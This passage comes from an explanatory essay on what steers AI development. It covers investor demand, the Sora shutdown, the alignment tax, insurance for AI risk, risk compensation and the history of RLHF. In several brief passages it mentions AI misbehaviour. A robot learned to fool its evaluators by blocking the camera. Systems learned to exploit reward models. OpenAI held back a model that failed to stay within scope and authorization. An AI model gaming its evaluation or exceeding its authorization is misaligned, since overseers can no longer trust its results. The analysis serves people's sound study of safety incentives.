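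Investment, revenue and skill rose together, and each probably contributed to the others. Anthropic concentrated on programming before it had much revenue, which fits the idea that expected returns came first. But programming skill also attracts investors. When PitchBook's analysts rated how well Anthropic could hold off competitors, they cited Claude's lead on a programming test, where it scored 69.2% against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers also respond to quality. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to customers' dislike of several of its models.

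The money may not have come from where Duesterhoeft expected, either. Menlo Ventures estimates that 55% of the additional spending on AI came from new budgets, rather than from existing budgets for labour or software. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, has reason to emphasise this, because companies and the public will accept AI more easily if it doesn't seem to threaten jobs. A company that pays for AI out of a new budget can also still hire fewer people the following year. But if the estimate is roughly right, some investors' reasons for backing the right product were partly wrong.

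### Other reasons to train models on code

Developers would have had good reasons to train models on code even without investors' interest, partly because a computer can grade the results. Menlo Ventures gives a similar reason for customers' interest, saying that they spend most where agents can act, learn a workflow and produce results that someone can verify. Verifiable results make programming both cheaper to teach to models and easier to sell. In the two-application model, this would raise both the productivity of research and the value of its output, and productivity had a much larger effect than value on how much a field produced.

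Engineers at AI companies also write code, so they quickly notice when a model programs badly, whereas they would need an accountant to tell them that it prepares tax returns badly. Anthropic builds its own products on the same tools it sells to customers, according to Rijo, so an improvement for one can benefit the other.

A model that writes code can also speed up AI research, which Mowshowitz regards as the core of Anthropic's business plan. This makes it hard to separate technical motives from financial ones. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu says the company is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI".

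Expected returns alone would have favoured developing AI for office work in general rather than programming in particular. Anthropic valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at $40 trillion a year. Programmers make up only a small share of those workers, but Menlo Ventures estimates that programming accounts for 44% of spending on AI applications. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and Claude Cowork, its agent for other office work, 11 months later. Rijo reports that people who use Claude at work but don't write code account for less than $75 a month each on average.

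Part of this gap may be a delay. Anthropic claims that businesses adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. But the size of the market can't explain the delay, because the market for other office work was larger all along. Expected returns are a good explanation of why developers want to automate office work at all, but ease of training better explains why they got to programming first.

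### Mathematics

Mathematics helps distinguish between these two explanations because computers can check many of the answers, but few customers pay for them. If progress depended mainly on expected sales, AI should have improved much more slowly at mathematics than at office work.

AI's mathematical ability advanced very quickly. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

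The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if a similar share of the hardest problems had been impossible to answer correctly in 2025, the best model would still have solved fewer than one in ten of the rest.

Direct revenue can hardly explain the development of AI that can solve research problems in mathematics. The largest application markets that Menlo Ventures names are programming, AI assistants and healthcare. Some engineers and financial analysts would pay for a model that is good at mathematics, but few of them need one that can do research.

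Investor demand could still explain the development of mathematical ability if training on mathematics improves skills that do sell. Experiments on carry-over between skills give only mixed evidence that it does, at least for small models.

Mathematical results may also work as advertising. An investor who can't judge the code a model writes can still understand that it solved a problem no earlier model could solve, and so can a researcher deciding where to work. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, which suggests that it saw some value in a public measure of mathematical progress. If skill at mathematics is a step toward AI that does scientific research, the eventual returns could be enormous.

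Any of these could be true, but if a capability counts as profitable whenever someone can imagine it leading to profit, no capability could count against the claim that investors direct development. To test that claim meaningfully, "return" has to mean something investors could have estimated in advance, such as product sales. Mathematics is a counterexample by that standard.

A simpler explanation is that automatic grading made AI's mathematical ability easier to improve. Ease of checking would also explain the rapid progress in programming, while demand would explain why only programming became a large business.

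Demand may matter more as developers take on tasks that are harder to grade, including much office work. A company has less reason to pay to train models on these tasks unless it expects someone to buy the result. Developers may therefore have started with skills that were easy to train and given expected revenue more weight later.

### Sora

If developers follow expected returns, we should also see them drop work that earns too little. OpenAI did so with Sora, an app that made short videos from written descriptions. The app launched with a new video model on 30 September 2025 and has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

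Cost was a large part of Sora's problem. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on making videos for users, and quotes an executive who called the situation "completely unsustainable". At that rate, the videos would have cost about $5.5 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI had reached in 2025. The estimate comes from outside OpenAI and covers running the model rather than training it.

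OpenAI explained little in public. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) collects reports that it wanted to use the computing power for programming, reasoning and text, which earn more. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had recently told staff that the company was "orienting aggressively" toward productive uses, particularly in businesses, where Anthropic was strong. OpenAI was also preparing to go public. *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company planned to build the offering around business applications and was cutting back on what it called "side quests".

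This is the clearest case here of investors' expectations affecting a developer's choices, since a company about to sell shares has to consider which of its businesses investors will value. It also shows that AI companies can't always pursue every promising project at once. OpenAI could raise billions of dollars, but chips take time to obtain. In the short run, its computing power behaved like the fixed budget in the two-application model, so using more of it for programming left less for video.

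The Sora app shut down even though Disney had agreed to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI and let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters. The agreement ended with the app, and according to Rahul M, no money was exchanged.

OpenAI gave up Sora as a product but only partly gave up the capability. Sora's research team continued to work on simulating the physical world, now for use in robotics. In October 2026, PYMNTS relayed a report that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers. The start-up's founders include the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on Sora. OpenAI's rivals xAI and Google had carried on with video, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Poor returns changed how OpenAI used its chips, but there is much weaker evidence that they changed the direction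 of the whole industry.

Money may not have been the only reason for the closure. Critics worried about nonconsensual images and realistic fake videos of real people, and users had made unauthorised videos of historical figures. OpenAI had high costs, better opportunities elsewhere and bad publicity at the same time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

### Evidence that isolates demand

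None of these cases includes a change in demand unrelated to the technology, like the change in demand for drugs as the American population aged. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) identifies one in China, in the demand for facial recognition, which police can use to identify people at a protest. Unrest in a city gives its government a new reason to buy the technology, and the unrest has little to do with recent improvements in the software.

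Beraja and colleagues identified 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and collected records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area. Firms that won a government contract produced about 49% more software products in the following two years than they had before. They made more software for both commercial customers and the government, and became more likely to export their products.

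The results also suggest that the extra work did not displace work elsewhere. Firms without contracts showed no detectable decline, as one would expect if the industry could expand to meet new demand.

The evidence that unrest led to government purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases led to innovation, because officials may have chosen firms that were about to grow anyway. Counting software products also doesn't measure their quality. Contracts can provide data as well as money. In a related study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts that gave firms access to a lot of surveillance video with contracts that gave them little. Firms with more video later developed more commercial software. Some of the effect of demand therefore came from the data that customers supplied, much as AI companies today learn from how people use their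 products.

*AI-tocracy* provides stronger evidence that buyers can steer AI development than any comparison of Claude's revenue with its test scores. But it concerns governments rather than investors, and facial recognition has a narrow purpose. Making a system better at recognizing faces doesn't also make it better at mathematics, whereas improving one skill in a large language model might improve others.

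In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they would like AI to take over, and had 52 AI experts judge which tasks AI could do. They matched these tasks with the products of companies funded by Y Combinator, a prominent investor in young start-ups. About 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate.

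Workers favoured automation for only 46.1% of the 844 tasks in the study, so start-ups that chose tasks at random would also have picked many that workers didn't want automated. The study suggests that workers' wishes have at most a modest influence on what investors fund, but it gives no evidence that investors seek out work people want to keep.

That would make sense if investors care about returns, because employers, rather than workers, usually pay for the software. An employer may want to automate an expensive task that its staff enjoy, but not a tedious one that takes them five minutes a week. Shao and colleagues measured what workers want, which may be a poor guide to what a start-up could earn. A better test of investors' influence would compare start-up funding with the wages that employers pay for each task, since Duesterhoeft expects AI to capture those wages.

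## How can safety research change which AI applications are profitable?

An employer who buys an AI agent to save on wages also has to consider what the agent could cost if something goes wrong. Safety research can change what a company can profitably sell by reducing that cost or revealing how large it is. It can remove an obstacle to a launch, or lower the alignment tax, which is the performance or money a company gives up to make a system safer. It can make harm measurable, so that buyers, insurers or courts can put a price on it. It can also create standalone products, or make a safer design competitive with a riskier one.

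### When a lower risk makes things worse

Suppose a company has enough staff and chips to build only one of two applications. Application A, an agent, earns $100 million but might cause an accident. An accident would cost the company $600 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and society as a whole, including the company, $3 billion. Application B, a simple drafting tool, earns $30 million without any risk.

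If the risk of an accident is 20%, the company expects accidents to cost it 0.2 × $600 million = $120 million. A is then worth −$20 million to the company, so it builds B.

Now suppose that safety researchers halve the risk to 10%. The company's expected accident cost falls to $60 million, which makes A worth $40 million to the company, and it builds A instead of B. But the expected accident cost to everyone is $300 million, so A's expected value to society is −$200 million. B would have been worth $30 million to society, so the research leaves society $230 million worse off in expectation.

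If p is the probability of an accident, A is worth 100 − 600p to the company and 100 − 3,000p to society, in millions of dollars. A therefore breaks even at a risk of 16.7% for the company and 3.3% for society. But the company could build B instead, so it chooses A only when A is worth more than B's $30 million, which means a risk below 11.7%. Society does better with A than with B only when the risk is below 2.3%. Between 2.3% and 11.7%, the company builds A even though B would be better for society.

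Further research, a change in who pays for accidents, or a better version of B would change the result. The values are in millions of dollars.

| Case | A's value to the company | A's value to society | B's value | What the company builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk | −20 | −500 | 30 | B |
| 10% risk | 40 | −200 | 30 | A |
| 1% risk | 94 | 70 | 30 | A |
| 10% risk, company pays for all harm | −200 | −200 | 30 | B |
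| 10% risk, research improves B | 40 | −200 | 50 | B |

At a 1% risk, A is better than B for both the company and society. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it builds B until A is safe enough to be the better choice for society too. Raising B's earnings to $50 million also makes the company switch back to B, although it would return to A if the risk fell below 8.3%.

The example treats profit as an application's only benefit. Applications are usually worth more to customers than the price they pay, and counting that gain would raise the risk that society should accept. But for A to match B at a 10% risk, A's customers would have to gain $230 million, more than twice what the company earns.

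### Removing an obstacle to launch

A company sometimes builds a product and then decides it can't release it. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Nearly two months later, after working on stronger safeguards, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

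OpenAI rates the new model's risk as "critical" in cybersecurity and "high" in biology and chemistry. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the model is also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI responded to these ratings with wider monitoring and stricter filters. OpenAI therefore sold the model with these safeguards, even though it considers the risk of the model speeding up AI development higher than for any model it had sold before.

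It's hard to know how much the safeguards contributed to the decision to launch. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also beat OpenAI's previous flagship on a test of agents, at less than a third of the cost. An agent that stays within its instructions is safer and also a better product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait for one.

Customers can face similar obstacles. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that gives more capable AI more authority, so a security breach can do more damage. If the firm's controls don't keep up, better AI can raise the expected damage more than it raises productivity, which gives the firm a reason to use less of it. Research that improves those controls would make more capable AI worth buying again.

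Regulation can be another obstacle. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that several governments were considering rules that would require AI systems to explain certain decisions. Progress in interpretability could help companies meet such rules and sell systems they otherwise couldn't.

When safety research removes an obstacle to using AI, it favours the applications that the obstacle was holding back. Companies, customers and regulators have the most reason to hold back dangerous applications, so this will often move investment toward riskier uses of AI.

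### Lowering the alignment tax

An AI system is *aligned* to the extent that it acts as its developer intended. Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this loss for models that reason step by step. If J₀ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ is its score afterwards, the tax is

max(0, J₀ − J₁).

For example, a fall from 80 to 74 is a tax of 6 points. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

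*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the alignment tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two later studies that found an alignment tax. In the first, RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. In the second, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability.

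The survey defines the tax as an inevitable sacrifice, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that the sacrifice is inevitable, partly because different studies measure different aspects of the trade-off. Researchers have also reduced the loss by training the model on safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning, or by not changing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning.

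A company cares about the tax in money rather than points. Suppose a safety measure would cut A's risk from 10% to 1%, saving the company $54 million in expected accident costs and society as a whole $270 million. If the measure worsens the agent enough to lose the company $80 million in sales, the company will refuse it, even though society would gain $190 million overall. If researchers reduce the lost sales to $40 million, the company will adopt it. A's value to the company then rises from $40 million to $54 million, and its value to society rises from −$200 million to $30 million.

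A lower tax can move investment toward a safer version of something a company was already going to build. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes this as pushing out the frontier between safety and usefulness. Its model assumes that developers choose the measures that provide the most safety for the cost, but the post notes that this isn't always true. For instance, a company that mainly wants to satisfy worried customers may prefer a measure those customers can see to one that works better.

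The tax also includes the effort of adopting a new method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and reduces capability only slightly. Its technique adds artificial text to a model's ordinary training data, so developers don't need a new algorithm.

In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger says he hates the term "alignment tax" because it implies that a company can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Many of the burdens he has in mind come from finding out whether a system is safe. For example, if people must approve an AI system's work, a process that could take milliseconds may take weeks while they discuss the results. Better training can prevent alignment from reducing a model's reasoning ability, but it doesn't shorten that delay. Krueger makes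 the same objection to claims of a "negative" alignment tax, where safety work makes a model more useful, as RLHF did.

### Putting a price on harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "priced liability wedge" for how much a risk affects a company's profits. Insurance requirements, lawsuits, disclosure rules and reputational damage all increase this effect.

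In the example, the company bears $600 million of a $3 billion loss, or one fifth. At a 10% risk, it would switch back to B if it had to bear slightly more than $700 million. Evidence that let a court trace a little more of the harm to the company could therefore change its decision. But at a 5% risk, the company would have to bear more than $1.4 billion before it preferred B.

Measuring risk can also change what companies build, without making anyone pay for more of the harm. Suppose several companies each want to build a version of A. Half of the versions have a 1% risk of costing their company $600 million and half have a 20% risk, but nobody can tell which are which. An insurer has to charge every company for the average risk of 10.5%, or $63 million. Each company keeps $37 million, which is more than B would earn, so they all build A. If researchers then develop a reliable test, the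 insurer can charge $6 million for the safer versions and $120 million for the riskier ones. The companies with the riskier versions switch to B.

Insurers are still far from pricing AI risk so precisely. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard policy wording in the United States, released optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

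Some insurers sell cover for AI, but not nearly enough for the largest developers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy that covers AI errors up to $50 million, a twelfth of the company's loss in the example. Before covering a system, insurers often use simulations to estimate how likely it is to make mistakes, which amounts to an audit.

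Better pricing may also lead more companies to use AI. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that a working insurance market would speed up adoption. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell policies from January 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policies can cover losses when an agent exceeds its authority, exposes data or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. With this coverage, a business that feared these mistakes may decide to use an agent. If the premium covers only what the business would have to pay, it leaves out the losses that other people would bear themselves.

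Inaccurate measurements could be worse than none. Guest and colleagues warn that safety work can create a false sense of security. They describe a robot that researchers trained to grasp objects, but that instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. If a test rated A's risk at 10% when it was really 20%, the company would build A expecting to make $40 million. At the true risk, the company's expected loss would be $20 million and society's would be $500 million.

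### Safety products and safer designs

A safety test can be a product as well as a way to price other products. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) describes DLTASKOP, a new company that wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk. Its founder, Erin Kenneally, says standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, though she has an interest in showing that insurers need something new. Investors can expect a return from funding such a company, but not from funding safety research that anyone can use for free.

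The market for safety products grows with the use of risky AI, since a firm with no agents has no reason to pay for monitoring them. Good monitoring also makes agents easier to sell, so investment in safety products can attract investment in the systems they protect against. The net effect on risk depends on how much danger the products remove.

Making a safer design competitive doesn't have this drawback, because the safer design replaces the riskier one. One such design is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions instead of acting on its own. But the safer design has to be worth more to the company than its rival. In the example, raising B's earnings from $30 million to $35 million wouldn't change the company's choice, because A is still worth $40 million to it. Raising them to $50 million would make it choose B, but it would switch back if A's earnings then rose above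 $110 million with its risk still at 10%.

### The temptation to deploy partly aligned systems

Krueger calls the danger in the worked example the "ditch of danger". Even a selfish company wouldn't find a badly aligned system worth deploying. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, although nobody fully understands how it works or can trust it. The company then has a strong incentive to deploy it, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others.

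Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is about 8,000. But the owner's chance of dying is only one in a million, and many people would take that risk for a billion dollars. Krueger hopes he wouldn't take it, but he expects that if such systems existed, someone would soon deploy one that killed everyone.

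Guest and colleagues call this problem the "dangerous valley". They argue that it also affects decisions about whether to start or continue training a model, since a sufficiently capable model could do harm before its release. Regulators and the public can also contribute to the problem by dropping their objections once a system seems safe enough. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* likewise describes a hypothetical in which developers test their systems and must reach some level of safety before selling them, but could still cause a catastrophe.

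A company may also respond to safer technology by making its system more powerful. *Notes on risk compensation* models a developer that chooses how much capability, C, to build after outsiders have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI is than the catastrophe. The developer maximises

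e^(−C/S) · (C + k).

When S is greater than k, the developer's best choice is C = S − k, which gives a survival probability of e^(−1 + k/S). If k is positive, this probability falls as S rises. With k = 1, for example, a developer with S = 1 takes no risk. If S rises to 2, the developer builds one unit of risky capability and the survival probability falls to 61%. If S rises to 4, the developer builds three units and the probability falls to 47%. Each improvement in safety lets the developer build more capability for the same risk, but the developer builds so much more that the total risk rises.

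This result depends on more capability always being worth more to the developer. If capability above C = 3 had no value, safety work beyond S = 4 would raise the chance of survival, to 90% at S = 30. Aeroplanes seem to have followed this pattern. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Early safety improvements made flying popular, while later ones made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

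People don't usually take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety improvement. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but many later studies of other activities found little or no such effect. *Notes on risk compensation* concludes that the offset is probably only partial in most cases. The offset also takes time, so risk falls at least until companies build something more powerful.

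Competition can increase the offset. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of companies that give up safety for performance to beat their rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* shows that rivalry in this model can wipe out all the benefit of a safety breakthrough, though the group considers an increase in total risk very unlikely in practice. Safety research reduces risk most reliably when companies care little about safety, because they have already pushed performance about as far as they can and can't easily respond to safer technology by taking more risk.

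A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* makes a similar objection to applying that model to AI, arguing that if safety concerns aren't holding companies back, safety research can't make them less cautious. The essay's author agreed that companies showed little restraint at the time, but thought this could well change. By late 2026 it had changed somewhat, since OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its training. Risk compensation is therefore a more realistic concern than when developers released nearly everything they built.

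### Who will use the research?

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) argues that whether any technical advance in AI safety is helpful depends on who uses it. An obedient AI will help a user who wants to build a dangerous system. Interpretability tools that help developers understand their models can also help them build more powerful ones. A truthful AI can answer questions from someone building an unsafe AI.

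Companies use advances in safety research almost immediately, both in their products and in the internal tools that speed up their work. Critch therefore expects this research to bring powerful AI sooner in nearly every case. He doesn't assume that sooner is worse, because a long delay might leave so much computing power unused that AI could later advance very suddenly. He concludes that researchers need a *social model*, an account of which people, companies and governments will use their work and what they will do with it.

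The worked example shows that such a model would have to include what the company would have done without the research. Cutting A's risk from 20% to 10% costs society $230 million if it persuades the company to launch A. If the company was going to sell A anyway, perhaps because it had underestimated the danger, the same cut benefits society by $300 million. A researcher who knows only that the risk fell by half can't tell which will happen.

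Alignment can do the most harm when whoever controls a system has bad intentions. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government that wants to use AI for mass surveillance. An unreliable system would limit what the government could do, but a well-aligned one would follow the government's instructions.

A commenter on Critch's post replied that his argument shows only that safety research might not help, not that it probably won't. If AI that escapes everyone's control is a much greater danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, making AI more obedient should help on average, even if it also speeds up development. This seems right, but it depends on a judgement about who will control AI and what else could go wrong, which is already a simple social model.

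Another commenter suggested that some technical work is overwhelmingly positive, such as tests for dangerous abilities and demonstrations of how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. This work makes people more cautious instead of making a product easier to sell. A third pointed out that this holds only if researchers publish the results, because a company could use the same findings privately to get around another developer's safeguards.

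### Getting past the dangerous middle

Safety research also prevents harm from products that companies already sell. Once the company has launched A at a 10% risk, cutting the risk to 5% saves society $150 million and doesn't tempt the company to launch anything new. In this example, research does harm only when it lowers the risk from above 11.7% to between 2.3% and 11.7%. If the risk stays above 11.7%, the research doesn't change what the company builds, and if the risk falls below 2.3%, everyone is better off.

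For this reason, a dangerous middle range can be an argument for more safety research rather than less. Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work extremely valuable. They expect that society can manage the problems they describe, for instance by requiring developers to get a licence before deploying a risky system.

How long the research takes also matters. Suppose the figures in the example apply to each year. Each year the company sells A at a 10% risk leaves society $230 million worse off than it would have been with B, while each year at a 1% risk leaves it only $40 million better off. Society would therefore need almost six years of the safer version to make up for one year of the dangerous one.

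The risk may not keep falling during those years, either. Revenue from a more useful system can fund a more capable one, and Guest and colleagues warn that capabilities could then advance faster than safeguards. Research that would have reduced the risk from today's agent to 1% might leave the risk from its more powerful successor at 10%.

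## What did training on human feedback do to AI investment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of safety research changing what an AI company could sell. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced it in 2017 as a way to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used a version of it to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. AI researchers have argued ever since about how much of the investment that followed would have come without RLHF.

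### From simulated robots to language models

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a rule for scoring what the system does. A video game's score can serve as that rule, but nobody knows how to write one for a task like scrambling an egg. If the rule leaves out part of what people want, the system can learn to score well without doing the job. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues linked this difficulty to a wider concern that AI systems would pursue goals at odds with human values. They also wanted a solution because it would let reinforcement learning take on many more tasks.

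Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If one clip scores 2 and the other scores 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

e² / (e² + e¹) = 73%.

The system then learned behaviour that scored well with the reward model, which could rate far more clips than any person could watch. People kept comparing new clips during training, because otherwise the system could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

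The system learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots with people rating less than 1% of what it did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it a backflip. Other researchers had already trained systems on human preferences in simpler settings, so the main advance was reducing the human feedback required enough to make the method practical for harder tasks.

Paul Christiano later explained that he saw RLHF as a first step. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on human judgements would be too expensive, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to show it was practical and then move on to harder problems, such as training AI on tasks people can't judge well. By his account, OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and some members of his team later began turning the results into a product.

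### InstructGPT

That product was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, for example, GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

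1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version from the first step, so that it couldn't stray into strange answers that happened to score well.

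People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of good answers, but people still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). Contractors who took no part in the training had similar preferences.

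The extra training took little computing. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the last step of training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a million billion calculations a second. They concluded that investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

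Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training, which removed most of the loss in other skills (the "alignment tax"). They wanted to avoid giving anyone a reason to choose a more capable but less aligned model.

InstructGPT's safety improved less clearly than its usefulness. When an answer should have relied only on text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did no better without that request and much worse when the prompt asked for something toxic. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so the model mostly did what users asked, even when the request was harmful.

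### ChatGPT and the $10 billion estimate

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and made it free so it could learn from users' feedback. The training method was nearly the same, but according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, OpenAI added conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

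In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up the development of dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered commercially. He also expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of progress in AI capabilities, because there were few of them and most weren't trying to speed it up.

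Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

Habryka supported this figure with a rough calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large technology companies spent internally. He guessed that the total could vary by about 50% depending on market conditions and how well products did, and that products accounted for half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the part that depended on products.

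Christiano at first objected that assigning credit this way would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment, because GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and the existence of OpenAI would each deserve credit for billions too. He then pointed out that independent influences partly cancel out. If 100 of them each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, their combined effect is typically √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion. A $10 billion effect from one very successful product is therefore more plausible than it sounds.

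Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he said he would probably accept an increase of $10 billion on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2 to 5%. They still disagreed about its effect. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka's guess was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money went more directly into building general AI than most AI investment did. He also worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race.

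The total is doubtful. Another participant calculated that $50 billion a year for AI at each of four large technology companies would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment per company, which seemed too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 employees. He guessed that the major companies spent about $50 billion combined. If total AI investment had been that small, Habryka's method would leave only $12.5 billion of variation for all AI products, and attributing $10 billion to ChatGPT alone would be hard to defend.

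Nobody in this exchange measured investment before and after ChatGPT, so the numbers are best read as the beliefs of two well-informed people. They are also estimates of ChatGPT's effect rather than RLHF's. To estimate RLHF's effect from them, we need to know how much of ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF and how soon someone else would have built something similar.

Suppose ChatGPT added $10 billion a year to AI investment. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. If RLHF deserves half the credit and another company would have developed it six months later, the safety researchers' work brought in 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $2.5 billion in additional investment over those six months. If RLHF deserves only 10% of the credit and another company would have developed it three months later, the figure is $250 million. These two plausible sets of assumptions give answers that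 differ by a factor of ten, even though both assume ChatGPT had the same effect on investment.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

InstructGPT offers some evidence on Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with a version of GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' written answers, and people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it doesn't show how much better the answers were or whether anyone would have paid more for them.

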